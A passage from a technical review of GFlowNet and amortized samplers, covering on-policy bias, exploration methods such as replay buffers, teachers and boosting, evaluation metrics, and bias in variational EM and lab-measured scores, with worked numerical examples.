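new b: log odds = (2a − 1) log 24

with the old values on the right. Starting from a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the next values are 0.13 and 0.93, and then 0.94 and 0.09. The sampler ends up alternating between (0.944, 0.056) and (0.056, 0.944), and it proposes mismatched switches about 89 per cent of the time. Plummer and colleagues prove that this cycle occurs when their algorithm updates both variables at once. Small on-policy steps from the same start would lead to 0.944 for both switches.

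All three on-policy resting points are performatively stable, since refitting any of them on its own draws returns the same sampler. This stability does not determine whether training that starts elsewhere will reach a resting point.

Training a separate backward policy also moves the target. Hu and colleagues show that when the main step sizes shrink like 1/t, the expected loss approaches the floor if the backward updates shrink faster than 1/t. If the backward updates shrink like 1/t^1.5, the loss also keeps its original convergence rate.

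### How one wrong step spreads

The same proportional error can do very different amounts of damage at different steps. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, start with a correct flow network, send an extra flow δ down one branch, and let it spread to the finished objects below. If the original total flow is F, the resulting total variation distance satisfies

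δ/(F + δ) × (1 − P) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(F + δ) × (1 − p_min)

Here P is the total posterior probability of the objects reachable through that branch, and p_min is the smallest posterior probability among them. The distance reaches its lower limit when the extra flow spreads among these objects in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and its upper limit when all of it goes to the least probable one.

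In a tree where ten two-way choices lead to 1,024 objects, each with R = 1, the first branch should carry a flow of 512 and the last step to any object should carry 1. Sending 10 per cent too much down the first branch gives a TV between 0.024 and 0.048, while the same proportional error at a last step gives about 0.0001. Yet a 10 per cent mismatch adds the same amount to the detailed-balance loss in either place, because that loss uses the logarithm of a ratio.

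In the two-fault version of the pump problem, the total flow is 10. From the "filter" state, the sampler can reach "filter only" and "both", which have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. If one extra unit of flow goes to "filter", the TV is between 0.027 and 0.082. If it goes to "motor" instead, the TV is at least 0.055, because the hypotheses reachable from "motor" have less total posterior probability.

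Da Silva and colleagues use this unevenness to motivate a weighted version of detailed balance. They divide the loss at each step by the number of finished objects still reachable from the next state. For a given set of trajectories, this is equivalent, up to an overall scale, to changing how often training visits each step. Training was faster on evolutionary trees and sets, and about as fast as before on sequences and grids.

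The weights are smaller at early steps, where an error can do the most harm. Da Silva and colleagues describe them as a heuristic choice, made partly to keep any one group of steps from dominating the loss. Early steps did dominate the loss in the two tasks that improved. Like any change in visits, the weighting can also alter which posterior a limited sampler settles on.

### Graphs that look the same to the network

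An independent sampler is crude, but common graph neural networks also can't represent some posteriors. In these networks, each node repeatedly combines its own description with those of its neighbours. They can't distinguish nodes to which the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a standard procedure for comparing graphs by their local structure, gives identical labels.

Da Silva and colleagues give an example in which the sampler can add either of two edges. The two choices look identical to the network, but lead to different graphs with R values of 4 and 8. The network has to give both choices the same probability, although the second should get twice as much. Visiting the graph with the higher R more often can't make the probabilities unequal.

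How often training visits each graph can still affect the pair's total probability. Suppose the sampler can also stop before adding an edge, for an R of 12. The two larger graphs should then have a combined probability of 50 per cent, because their R values, 4 and 8, also add up to 12. On-policy training visits them equally often and fits each with the geometric mean of 4 and 8, 5.66. Their combined probability settles at 11.31/(11.31 + 12), or 48.5 per cent. If 90 per cent of the visits to the pair go to the graph with the higher R, the fitted value rises to 7.46 and the combined probability to 55.4 per cent.

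Da Silva and colleagues experimented with eight-node graphs in which every node had three neighbours. Adding one edge produced either a graph with R = 0.1 or another with R = 0.9. An ordinary graph network chose each with 50 per cent probability throughout training. A "look-ahead" version, which also received a description of the graph that each choice would produce, learned the correct proportions.

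The limitation doesn't apply to trees built one edge at a time. Da Silva and colleagues prove that ordinary graph networks can represent any distribution over trees when the sampler builds them this way. They also prove that look-ahead networks can represent all the distributions that ordinary ones can, plus others. The extra descriptions take more computation, though.

### Detecting a poor compromise

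Scoring samplers by average log R ranked the posterior last in the earlier pump example, and one published accuracy measure has a similar flaw. It divides the average R of the sampler's draws by the average R of posterior draws and caps the result at 100 per cent. For the two switches, a sampler that always proposed 11 would score 100 per cent, because 11 has a higher R than the average posterior draw.

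Da Silva and colleagues found this problem in two GFlowNet variants that add intermediate rewards. They deliberately didn't require the flow into each finished object to equal R. The learned probability is then proportional to R multiplied by another number that the loss doesn't constrain, even when the loss is zero everywhere. Both variants scored 100 per cent on the accuracy measure for sets and for multisets, while correctly specified trajectory balance scored 94 and 81 per cent. The failure comes from a loss that doesn't require the sampler to match the posterior, rather than from limited capacity.

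Their alternative measure, flow consistency in subgraphs, compares the sampler's relative probabilities with those from R within small sets of finished objects. Z cancels within each set. On the set {00, 11}, the lopsided switch sampler gives 11 a share of 99.6 per cent instead of the 50 per cent R implies, so the error is obvious. On {11, 01}, its shares are 94.4 and 5.6 per cent, close to the correct 96 and 4.

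The measure had a rank correlation with total variation distance of 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. But its value still depends on which objects the test includes. If the test used batches of 100 draws from the lopsided sampler, only about 27 per cent of the batches would contain 00.

### The same target with different visits

Whitammer and colleagues varied the visits while sampling causal graphs from a Bayesian posterior. Each problem had 100 observations and a posterior with many peaks, but few enough possible graphs to calculate the posterior exactly. They kept the backward policy fixed and measured the error by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and equals zero when two distributions are identical.

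| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods had similar errors, as expected from their equal average gradients. Off-policy trajectory balance was far more accurate. Off-policy reverse KL did much worse on the larger graphs, although importance weights give it the same average gradient as the on-policy version. Whitammer and colleagues attribute similar results on molecules to the noise these weights add.

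The near-zero errors in the first row also show that a sampler for these graphs could represent the posterior almost exactly, so on-policy training seems to have failed because of poor coverage or slow learning rather than limited capacity. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that visits matter, but only indirect evidence about what a capacity-limited sampler would learn.

The molecule experiment had too many possible molecules for an exact comparison, so Whitammer and colleagues measured the correlation between log R and the log probability that the sampler gave to held-out molecules. Off-policy trajectory balance, with some uniformly random choices mixed into its training trajectories, gave the best fit. Its advantage was clearest when R was concentrated on fewer molecules.

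Visiting graphs more evenly during training doesn't always help. Atanackovic and Bengio found that evenly spread training points produced a poor sampling distribution. This may be because a limited network then uses much of its capacity on graphs that a good sampler would rarely produce.

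## How far do exploration methods repair the bias?

In the two-switch example, spreading 37 per cent of the visits evenly removed the lopsided answers. That is easy with four combinations, but there are about 10^72 causal graphs on 20 variables, and nearly all evenly chosen visits would go to graphs that explain the data very badly. Exploration methods instead direct the extra visits to hypotheses that the sampler neglects but that may still have a high R.

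Most exploration methods use trajectory balance or a similar loss, which can be computed on points from any source. They can therefore change which points training visits without changing the reward R. Reaching the hypotheses that the sampler misses is harder.

### Random actions

The simplest method replaces some of the sampler's choices with random ones. Suppose a hypothesis consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and the sampler has collapsed onto a single hypothesis. If each choice has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a coin toss, the trajectory departs from the sampler's usual choice 5 per cent of the time at each step. The table gives the chance that one trajectory reaches a particular missing hypothesis. The last column is for a program that instead makes 10 per cent of trajectories entirely random.

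| Choices that differ | Random choices within trajectories | Entirely random trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 |
| 5 | 0.00000014 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 6 × 10^−14 | 0.0000001 |

Random choices within trajectories therefore favour hypotheses close to those the sampler already proposes. Entirely random trajectories do not favour these here, but they would need about ten million attempts to reach any given hypothesis.

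Tempering flattens the sampler's own probabilities. For example, if the pump sampler proposes the power fault once in a million draws, replacing its probabilities with their square roots and rescaling them raises this to about once in 1,400 draws. This helps with hypotheses that the sampler has almost stopped proposing, but not with those whose probability is already zero.

The best evidence that random actions help comes from the causal-graph comparison described earlier, which Deleu reports in more detail. On five variables, trajectory balance had an error of 0.277 when trained on-policy and 0.0005 when trained off-policy, with some of the data coming from random actions. The error is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 in natural logarithms, so the on-policy error was 40 per cent of the maximum. A version of detailed balance that also replayed stored steps did about as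 well as off-policy trajectory balance.

Five variables allow only 29,281 graphs, so choosing edges at random can reach a large share of them. For 20 variables, Deleu could only check whether log R rose in step with the sampler's estimated log probability on 1,000 graphs drawn from the sampler itself. It roughly did, but as Deleu acknowledges in the thesis, this check provides little information about peaks the sampler missed.

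Random actions can also fail to reach the states where the loss rules out a wrong solution. Deleu's version of detailed balance compares the probability of stopping at one graph with the probability of stopping at the next. A sampler can come close to satisfying it by making stopping ever less likely everywhere. Only complete graphs, to which no edge can be added, rule this out, because the sampler has to stop there. Training rarely visited them, and the sampler learned to keep adding edges regardless of R. Taking one of the two stopping probabilities from a frozen copy of the network, refreshed periodically, prevented this.

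### Stored points and searches around them

A replay buffer can stop the sampler from losing a hypothesis it once found, but it can't contain one that training has never visited. Local search can reach some unvisited hypotheses by starting from a good stored point, changing part of it, and keeping or rejecting the change according to R, often with a few steps of MCMC.

Carter, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested both on the Ising model of magnets, and Zykova-Myzina and colleagues reproduce their results. The model extends the two-switch example to 256 switches on a 16 × 16 grid, where neighbours tend to be in the same state. At the lower of the two temperatures tested, nearly all the switches are in the same state, and the target gives equal probability to mostly on and mostly off. The samplers were diffusion models for discrete data, trained by trajectory balance. The table gives the lower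 and upper bounds on log Z, which are equal when the sampler is exact, and the average imbalance between on and off, which should be zero.

| Training data | Lower bound | Upper bound | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's current draws | 309.79 | 377.92 | 0.97 |
| With a replay buffer | 310.42 | 310.56 | 0.04 |
| With a replay buffer and MCMC | 310.43 | 310.55 | 0.02 |

The on-policy sampler had lost one half of the target. A sampler that matches one half exactly and never proposes the other has a lower bound of log Z − log 2, which is about 0.69 below the true value. The measured shortfall is about 0.7. The buffer removed nearly all of the shortfall, and MCMC added little. Presumably the sampler still proposed both halves early in training, so the buffer had examples of each.

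Sequential Monte Carlo builds many candidate hypotheses in parallel. After each step, it weights the candidates, copies those with high weights and drops others. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* uses the learned sampler to propose the steps and its learned flows to weight the candidates, then trains the sampler on those that survive.

Suppose the pump sampler proposes the power fault 1 per cent of the time and divides the remaining probability correctly among the other explanations. Among 1,000 draws, about ten are power faults, each with a weight R/q of 100, while the other 990 each have a weight of 9.1. Resampling by weight raises the power fault's share to the correct 10 per cent. But if the sampler proposes it once in a million draws, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no power faults, and resampling cannot add one. For hypotheses built in many steps, weighting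 unfinished candidates can help before the hypotheses are complete, if the learned flows already favour candidates that lead to the missing region.

A few large weights can dominate the training batch, so the method flattens them when they become too uneven. Flattening them doesn't bias the target because trajectory balance needs no importance weights. The paper reports better fits than earlier methods on artificial targets with several peaks and on the shapes of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule.

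Unlike these methods, annealing temporarily changes the target. Training starts with a flattened R and gradually restores the true one. In the pump example, replacing R with its square root raises the power fault's share of the target from 10 to 19 per cent, so a sampler early in training is more likely to propose it. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues annealed their own Ising runs for the first 40,000 of 50,000 updates. The last stage must use the true R because, as Deleu points out, permanently dividing log R by a constant to make training easier would train the sampler to match a different distribution.

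### Networks trained to find errors

Unlike the methods described so far, *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures where the sampler is wrong. It trains a second network, the teacher, to propose points where the sampler has a large error. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia and colleagues) describes the logarithm of the teacher's reward as roughly the logarithm of the squared residual plus a multiple of log R. The reward gives more weight to errors where the sampler's probability is too low than to errors where it is too high.

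For the sampler that proposes the power fault once in a million draws, the squared residual is 135 at the power fault and nearly zero elsewhere. If the teacher doubles the squared residual for neglected hypotheses, adds 0.01 and multiplies by R, its rewards are 0.06 for the filter, 0.03 for the motor and 270 for the power fault. A fully trained teacher would then propose the power fault almost every time. These rewards would change as the sampler improved, so the teacher's target depends on the sampler's output by design, while the sampler's own target stays at R/Z.

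A related method, Sibling Augmented GFlowNets, rewards its second network, the explorer, for novelty. It measures novelty by how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network at a given state. Dall'Antonia and colleagues object that prediction errors and R are in different units, so mixing them can send the explorer back to regions the sampler has already learned.

Their alternative, divergent trajectory balance, sorts hypotheses by a threshold α. The sampler's implied R is its probability for a hypothesis multiplied by its learned Z. The second network, the explorer, then has the target

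R(x) if the implied R(x) is below α R(x), and 0 otherwise

They also allow R to be raised to a power. The main sampler trains on its own draws and the explorer's, weighted in proportion to their learned Z values. In the pump example with α = 0.2, a value used in several of their experiments, only the power fault is below the threshold. The explorer's Z should be 1 and the sampler's is 9, so the power fault gets 10 per cent of the training weight instead of a millionth. A hypothesis whose probability is only three times too low wouldn't fall below the threshold, so the sampler would have to correct it from its own draws.

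Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that the main sampler reaches the correct distribution when both losses are at their minimum. If α is at most 1, the explorer's Z is zero at that point, so the explorer no longer contributes.

The explorer still has to find the power fault. They also prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same region, the explorer's average update raises the total probability of everything outside that region. But for a network that turns scores into probabilities, this push is proportional to the probability still outside. If that probability is one in a million, the power fault's score rises by only about 0.0000007 per unit of learning rate. The explorer could also reduce its loss by shrinking its Z, and so stop contributing before it found anything. In practice, much may depend on the random actions they also mix into the explorer's draws.

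A network's uncertainty can also guide the search. Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a random input to the sampler. Different values of this input produce different policies, which should disagree most where training has provided little data. On grids with four peaks, their best version found all four within 16,000 trajectories at 8 × 8 squares and 32,000 at 16 × 16, while on-policy trajectory balance struggled to find them all. These tests are weak, since computing R for every square of the smaller grid takes only 64 evaluations. The on-policy baseline also took no random actions, so the results don't show that the method beats adding them, which is the simplest remedy.

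### Training new samplers on the remainder

*Boosted GFlowNets* freezes a trained sampler and trains another on the part of R that the first has missed. In the pump example, a sampler that never proposes the power fault has an implied R of 6, 3 and 0. The remainder is 0, 0 and 1, so the second sampler should learn to propose only the power fault, with a Z of 1. Drawing from the first sampler with probability 9/10 and the second with probability 1/10 then gives the exact posterior.

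One version of the loss fits the new sampler directly to the remainder. Another fits the sum of the old and new samplers to R, which avoids fitting to a negative remainder when the old sampler's implied R exceeds the true R. Neither version can correct that excess, because a new sampler can only add probability. If the first sampler had an implied R of 2 for the power fault, later ones could not bring it down to 1. The proof that extra samplers do no harm assumes that the frozen ones are exactly right where they have learned.

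The main test uses a 31 × 31 grid. Each trajectory starts at the centre and takes 30 steps, moving one square or staying put at each step. The table shows the distance from the target, in thousandths, averaged over six runs. The version tested here fits the sum.

| Target | Random actions | One sampler | Two samplers | Three samplers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussians | None | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
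| Eight Gaussians | 30% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rings | None | 1.7 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Rings | 30% | 1.7 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Moons | None | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Moons | 30% | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

If these figures are averages over the 961 squares, as seems likely from their size, 1.7 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.8 and 0.26 to about 0.12. On the rings, boosting corrected most of the error, while random actions alone corrected none. A completely random walk of 30 steps rarely reaches an outer ring because its endpoint has a standard deviation of only 3.5 squares from the centre along each axis. On the eight Gaussians, random actions did about as well as boosting. Combining the two was worse than boosting alone on the rings and moons, and on the rings the results varied widely between runs.

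Boosting also takes more computation, because each new sampler needs an estimate of the R implied by every earlier one. This usually requires drawing extra trajectories backwards from each finished object.

### What each method can reach

None of these methods needs to know where the missing peaks are, but each has its own way of failing to find them.

| Method | What it changes | Regions it favours | What it needs to find a missing region |
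|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Visits | Near neighbours of current proposals | A short enough detour |
| Tempered sampler | Visits | Hypotheses with low but positive probability | Some remaining probability |
| Replay buffer | Visits | Earlier finds | A past visit |
| Local search | Visits | Neighbours of good points | A route that R does not block |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Visits | Candidates proposed too rarely for their R | At least one candidate leading there |
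| Annealing | The target, temporarily | Regions between and around peaks | A peak that survives as R sharpens |
| Teacher or explorer | Visits, through a second network with its own target | Large errors, usually with high R | A second network that gets there |
| Boosting | The target of each new sampler, but not of the whole set | Whatever R remains | A new sampler that gets there |

If the sampler is capacity-limited, a teacher that concentrates on large errors may improve the rare hypotheses at the expense of common ones.

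### Finding good objects and matching the posterior

Many exploration papers count how many high-scoring objects training finds. The count is useful to a chemist who wants candidates to test, but it doesn't measure posterior accuracy. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues point out that a sampler can do well on such counts while concentrating on a few peaks and badly misrepresenting the rest. Deleu gives an extreme example from causal graphs, where a sampler that always returned the graph used to generate the data would score perfectly on the standard distance measure, even though its samples would show no uncertainty.

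Dall'Antonia and colleagues report both kinds of result. On a small grid and on random-walk tasks like those above, their method came closest to the target distribution. On sequences, bags of items and a packing problem, they measured the rewards of the best distinct objects found so far. On antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids, their method found about ten times as many distinct candidates with predicted activity of at least 95 per cent as the other methods. There are about 10^13 possible peptides, so this experiment doesn't show whether the sampler proposed them in the right proportions.

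The peptide experiment in *Boosted GFlowNets* shows how noisy such counts can be. The table gives the mean number of distinct high-scoring peptides over five runs, followed by the standard deviation. The two-sampler columns give the results for fitting the remainder and for fitting the sum.

| Random actions | One sampler | Two, fitted to remainder | Two, fitted to sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 ± 11 | 2,672 ± 5,870 | 41 ± 16 |
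| 10% | 70,363 ± 104,681 | 113,658 ± 78,879 | 72,602 ± 104,523 |
| 20% | 14,872 ± 25,537 | 59,537 ± 46,819 | 6,067 ± 8,068 |
| 30% | 4,958 ± 6,594 | 59,787 ± 23,865 | 163 ± 40 |

Adding 10 per cent random actions to a single sampler increased the peptide count about 2,000-fold, far more than boosting did without random actions. With 10 per cent random actions, the advantage of boosting is well within the spread between runs, though it is clearer at 30 per cent. Fitting the sum had worked well for matching distributions on the grids, but it found far fewer peptides than a single sampler at 30 per cent.

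### Does better on-policy training remove the need?

Zykova-Myzina and colleagues found that Ent-PPO, their version of proximal policy optimization, matched or outperformed the standard GFlowNet losses across their tests. It collects trajectories from the current sampler, without a separate explorer. On three problems with 65,536 to 161,051 possible objects, where they could calculate exact error, even the version that used each batch only once did at least as well as the alternatives. On the Ising target above, Ent-PPO had bounds of 310.47 and 310.50, slightly closer together than those of the diffusion sampler with a buffer and MCMC. The two studies used different networks and amounts of training, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

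These results weaken the claim that on-policy training inevitably loses peaks, but they provide much less evidence against off-policy data. In the molecule experiments, the nominally off-policy baselines also trained on the current sampler's trajectories, so the experiments compared ways of learning from on-policy data. On the larger molecule task, trajectory balance had a lower bound similar to Ent-PPO's but a worse score on molecules from a fixed dataset, which suggests that it had lost some peaks. Ent-PPO's better updates reduced that problem with the same source of data.

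Zykova-Myzina and colleagues tried random actions for the molecule baselines, which made performance slightly worse. The length of the trajectories may explain this. A molecule can take up to 128 steps, and if 5 per cent of actions were random, only about one in 700 trajectories of that length would contain no random actions. The target was also proportional to the predicted score raised to the 16th power, so a change that lowered the score by a fifth would lower R by 97 per cent. Random actions would therefore mostly produce molecules with negligible posterior probability. This is a good reason to doubt that random actions help with long constructions, but it isn't evidence against buffers, teachers or boosting, which they didn't test on the molecule task.

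The success of on-policy training also depends on how deep the valleys between peaks are. In their tests, an earlier policy-gradient method did worse than originally reported. They traced most of the difference to the value of R between the peaks, which was 0.01 in the original grids but is 0.001 in the usual benchmark. With the higher value, a sampler that is learning correctly spends more time in the valleys and so has more chances to reach the next peak.

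Raykov and Veiga also change the update rather than the data. Their natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the sampler's distribution rather than its parameters. For the pump sampler that rarely draws the power fault, the ordinary reverse-KL gradient raises the fault's score by about 0.00001 per unit of learning rate. The natural gradient raises it by 11.6 relative to the other two, and one full step would produce the exact posterior. But this calculation uses R at all three explanations. A program that estimates the gradient only from the sampler's draws still needs about a million draws to get one of the power fault, whose R is 1.

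Deleu, and separately Carter and colleagues, tested off-policy data more directly by keeping the loss the same and changing the source of the points. Both found large improvements on targets with several peaks. Neither tried Ent-PPO, so better on-policy updates might also close some of the gap.

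## What changes when the posterior's own score is learned or measured?

Exploration methods depend on R staying fixed. Even if a sampler has long neglected the power fault, R is still 1 when a program visits it, and the loss pushes the sampler back towards the right answer. But if R comes from a model that is still learning, the sampler's mistakes can change the model until it agrees with them.

### A model fitted to its sampler's guesses

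Suppose the engineer looks after many valves and doesn't know what share of them leak. As before, an intact valve sets off its alarm on 20 per cent of days and a leaking valve on 60 per cent. Today 40 per cent of the valves have set off alarms, which suggests that half of them leak.

The standard way to fit such a model is expectation-maximization (EM). The E-step computes the probability that each valve leaks under the current model, and the M-step adjusts the model to fit those inferences and the data together. Variational EM replaces the exact inferences with those of a sampler q trained by reverse KL. The wake phase of the wake-sleep algorithm updates its model in the same way.

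Both steps raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is still log Z_θ minus the reverse KL. Z_θ is the probability of the data under the model, and the subscript θ marks quantities that now depend on the model's parameters.

When the model is fixed, Z is constant, so the only way to raise the ELBO is to improve the sampler, which reduces the reverse KL. When the model is also learned, changing its parameters can also raise the ELBO, either by making the data more probable or by moving the model's posterior closer to the sampler's current distribution.

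The table shows what happens if the sampler has stopped proposing leaks. The figures are averages per valve.

| Leaking share in the model | Sampler | Log-likelihood | Reverse KL | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exact | −0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
| 0.5 | Never proposes a leak | −0.673 | 0.798 | −1.471 |
| 0 | Never proposes a leak | −0.778 | 0 | −0.778 |

The M-step moves from the second row to the third. Every guess it receives is "intact", so it sets the leaking share to zero. The ELBO improves, nearly halving in magnitude, but the data become less probable, by a factor of about 10^45 for a thousand valves.

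Exploration no longer helps, because R is now 0 when a program visits "leaking". The sampler matches the model's posterior exactly, and its loss is zero at every point evaluated in training. The remaining evidence of a problem is that the model predicts alarms from 20 per cent of valves when 40 per cent had them. A developer therefore has to test the model against the data as well as the sampler against the model.

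The data can undo the damage if leaks still have nonzero probability and the inferences are accurate. Starting from a leaking share of 0.1 per cent, exact EM would at first multiply that share by 1.5 each round.

### Models that are easy to explain

A capacity-limited sampler biases the model even if training visits every hypothesis. In the two-switch example, the best independent sampler had a reverse KL of 0.64 from a posterior where the switches nearly always matched. Suppose the engineer compares that linked model with one where the switches are unrelated, and each day's readings have probability 0.15 under the linked model and 0.10 under the unrelated one.

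| Model | Log-likelihood per day | Reverse KL | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked switches | −1.90 | 0.64 | −2.54 |
| Unrelated switches | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |

The ELBO is higher for the unrelated switches. After 100 such days, the data are about 4 × 10^17 times more probable under the linked model, but its ELBO is still lower. More data can't correct this, because the log-likelihood and the reverse KL both grow in proportion to the number of days.

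A large reverse KL does no harm if it is the same for every model under comparison. Suppose the log records exactly whether the switches matched, and the engineer wants to learn how often they do. On a matching day the posterior is split equally between 00 and 11, so an independent sampler has to pick one of them and stick to it, at a reverse KL of 0.69. That figure is the same on mismatched days and for any matching rate, so variational EM learns the right rate. The bias comes from the last term in

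gradient of ELBO = gradient of log Z_θ − gradient of reverse KL

where both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. What matters is therefore how steeply the mismatch changes with the model.

Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, studied simple models in which a hidden state changes over time. Variational inference failed to carry uncertainty forward, and variational EM gave systematically biased parameters. A sampler that treated the states as independent sometimes biased the parameters less than one that kept some of the links between them. This can happen when the better approximation has a smaller mismatch that changes faster with the parameter being fitted.

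When two neighbouring states are correlated, a sampler that draws them independently and minimizes reverse KL understates their uncertainty. If their joint posterior is Gaussian with correlation ρ, the best such sampler gives each state a standard deviation √(1 − ρ²) times the true one, and its reverse KL is −½ log(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Sampler's standard deviation, as a share of the true one | Reverse KL |
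|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.96 |

So the sampler reports the least uncertainty when its approximation is worst.

Later work has found the same bias elsewhere, though it doesn't always favour the simple sampler. In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema considers models that learn both a hidden state and the rule by which it changes. Assuming that the two are independent makes the estimate of the rule's noise biased, and Cheema proves that avoiding excessive bias requires dropping that assumption. *Censor Dependent Variational Inference* (2025) describes the problem in survival analysis, where some patients leave a study before the event of interest. If the sampler can't get close to the right distribution, the fitted parameters can't reach the maximum-likelihood values. Larger networks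 reduce the mismatch, but according to *Generative Models* (2026), it generally remains non-negligible when training ends.

### A more flexible sampler

If the bias comes from the sampler's limits, a less limited sampler should reduce it. Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* by using a GFlowNet with reward R_θ for the E-step. The M-step trains the model on the explanations the GFlowNet draws.

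The smallest test has four large clusters, each made of four smaller ones at fixed offsets. The model has to learn where the large clusters are. A point may belong to the top left of one large cluster or the top right of another, so its large-cluster and small-cluster assignments depend on each other. The log-likelihoods per point after sixty rounds, averaged over twenty runs, were as follows.

| E-step | Log-likelihood |
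|---|---|
| Exact | −5.79 |
| Independent sampler | −7.26 |
| GFlowNet | −5.77 |
| (True cluster positions) | −5.62 |

The independent sampler put the clusters in the wrong places. The GFlowNet did as well as exact inference, so almost all the damage in this test came from the independence assumption rather than from learning the model and sampler together.

The reward keeps changing as the model learns, and a sampler that lags behind it will bias the next M-step. Hu and colleagues therefore update the model only when a running average of the GFlowNet's loss is below a threshold. This helps with a slow sampler but protects less well against one that has dropped a hypothesis, because the loss on the sampler's own draws can then be close to zero. To recover missing hypotheses, they use flattened or partly random proposals and a sleep phase.

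In the valve example, a sleep phase would correct the sampler only if it came before the M-step set the model's leaking share to zero. While the share was still 0.5, half the simulated valves would leak. Once the share was zero, none would, and the sleep phase would reinforce the sampler's mistake.

A harder test was learning a grammar from English sentences of up to 20 words. Exact inference is possible for simple grammars, which gives a fair comparison. Better results have a lower loss per word and agree more with trees drawn by human experts.

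| Method | Loss per word | Agreement with human trees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over trees | 5.61 | 39.5 |
| Exact draws of trees | 5.74 | 31.2 |
| MCMC draws, 1,000 steps | 5.88 | 22.3 |
| GFlowNet | 5.70 | 34.9 |
| GFlowNet with a fading preference for human-like tree shapes | 5.79 | 48.4 |

The GFlowNet matched exact draws here too. In the last row, the extra preference started strong and faded during training, yet the final grammar agreed much better with human trees while fitting the sentences slightly worse. When the model and sampler learn together, a temporary influence on the sampler can determine which model they end up with. With a fixed R and a flexible enough sampler, later training could have erased that influence.

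In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Hu and colleagues trained the image model on the GFlowNet's most probable choice at each step instead of on random draws. This sped up convergence but raised the test loss from 74.2 to 76.2 for the smallest code. They acknowledge that training this way biases the M-step.

### Scores that somebody has to measure

In molecule or sequence design, R may depend on a property that only a laboratory can measure. Chemists can't test every candidate, so they fit a score model to the results so far, train a sampler on that model, measure some of the sampler's proposals, and refit the model. How often the sampler proposes a molecule doesn't change the molecule's true activity, but it does affect the fitted score, because it influences which molecules the laboratory tests.

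Suppose a familiar molecule has a well-measured activity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new molecule has a true activity of 0.9, but its only measurement is noisy and gave 0.1. The target is proportional to exp(β × activity), so a higher β concentrates it on the most active molecules. The values in the table are for a sampler that fits the estimated scores perfectly.

| β | Correct share for the new molecule | Share under the fitted score | Average draws before a retest |
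|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 38% | 3 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.7% | 150 |
| 30 | 99.99% | 0.00003% | 3.3 million |

An overestimated molecule is likely to be chosen for measurement, which corrects the error, but an underestimated one tends to be passed over, so its error persists. Computing R again, as one could for the power fault, would return the same wrong number, so only another measurement can correct it.

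Choosing which molecules to measure doesn't by itself distort Bayesian inference about their activities. Let f stand for the true activities. After several rounds,

p(f | record) ∝ p(f) × product over rounds of [P(choice | earlier record) × p(result | choice, f)]

The choice probabilities don't depend on f, so they cancel. In the simulated valve data, the proposal changed the answer because the hypotheses were drawn from it. The cancellation requires that each choice be based only on the earlier record and that the inference use the whole record, so it fails if the chemists discard disappointing results. It also doesn't show how soon they will measure the right molecules.

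*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) analyzes this second case. In each round, a learner draws a point, receives the point's score plus zero-mean noise, and updates its estimates. The learner's total error is the sum over rounds of the reverse KL from its sampling distribution to the correct one, divided by β.

Small errors in the score matter less here than in a search for the single best option. With two options of equal true score and a β of 1, overestimating one by 0.1 gives a reverse KL of 0.00125, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives 0.00497, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the divergence. The total divergence over many rounds therefore depends on the squares of the uncertainties. If the uncertainty after n measurements is 1/√n, the uncertainties sum to about 198 over 10,000 rounds, but their squares sum to only about 10.

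Let w be the width of the confidence interval at the point drawn in a given round, and let scores lie between 0 and C. Apart from a small term for the chance that the intervals miss the true scores, the expected total error is at most the following.

| Score the sampler uses | Bound on the total error |
|---|---|
| Any value inside the interval, such as the best estimate | ½ β exp(βC) × sum of w² |
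| The top of the interval | The smaller of sum of w and ½ β × sum of w² |
| A random draw from the posterior over score functions | The smaller of sum of w and β × sum of w² |

The bound in the last row also averages over the prior on score functions. The bounds also hold for forward KL, so they cover neglected options too.

With C equal to 1, the factor exp(βC) is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 10. It appears only in the first row, which includes the usual practice of training on the best estimate. When β is high, a sampler trained this way can keep choosing a well-measured option and overlook an underestimated one, as in the molecule example. Training on the top of the interval prevents this. If one measurement leaves the new molecule's interval stretching up to 1.0, a sampler with β at 10 would propose it 98 per cent of the time. The laboratory would soon discover the underestimate,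 so deliberately using a wrong R for a while makes the final R more accurate.

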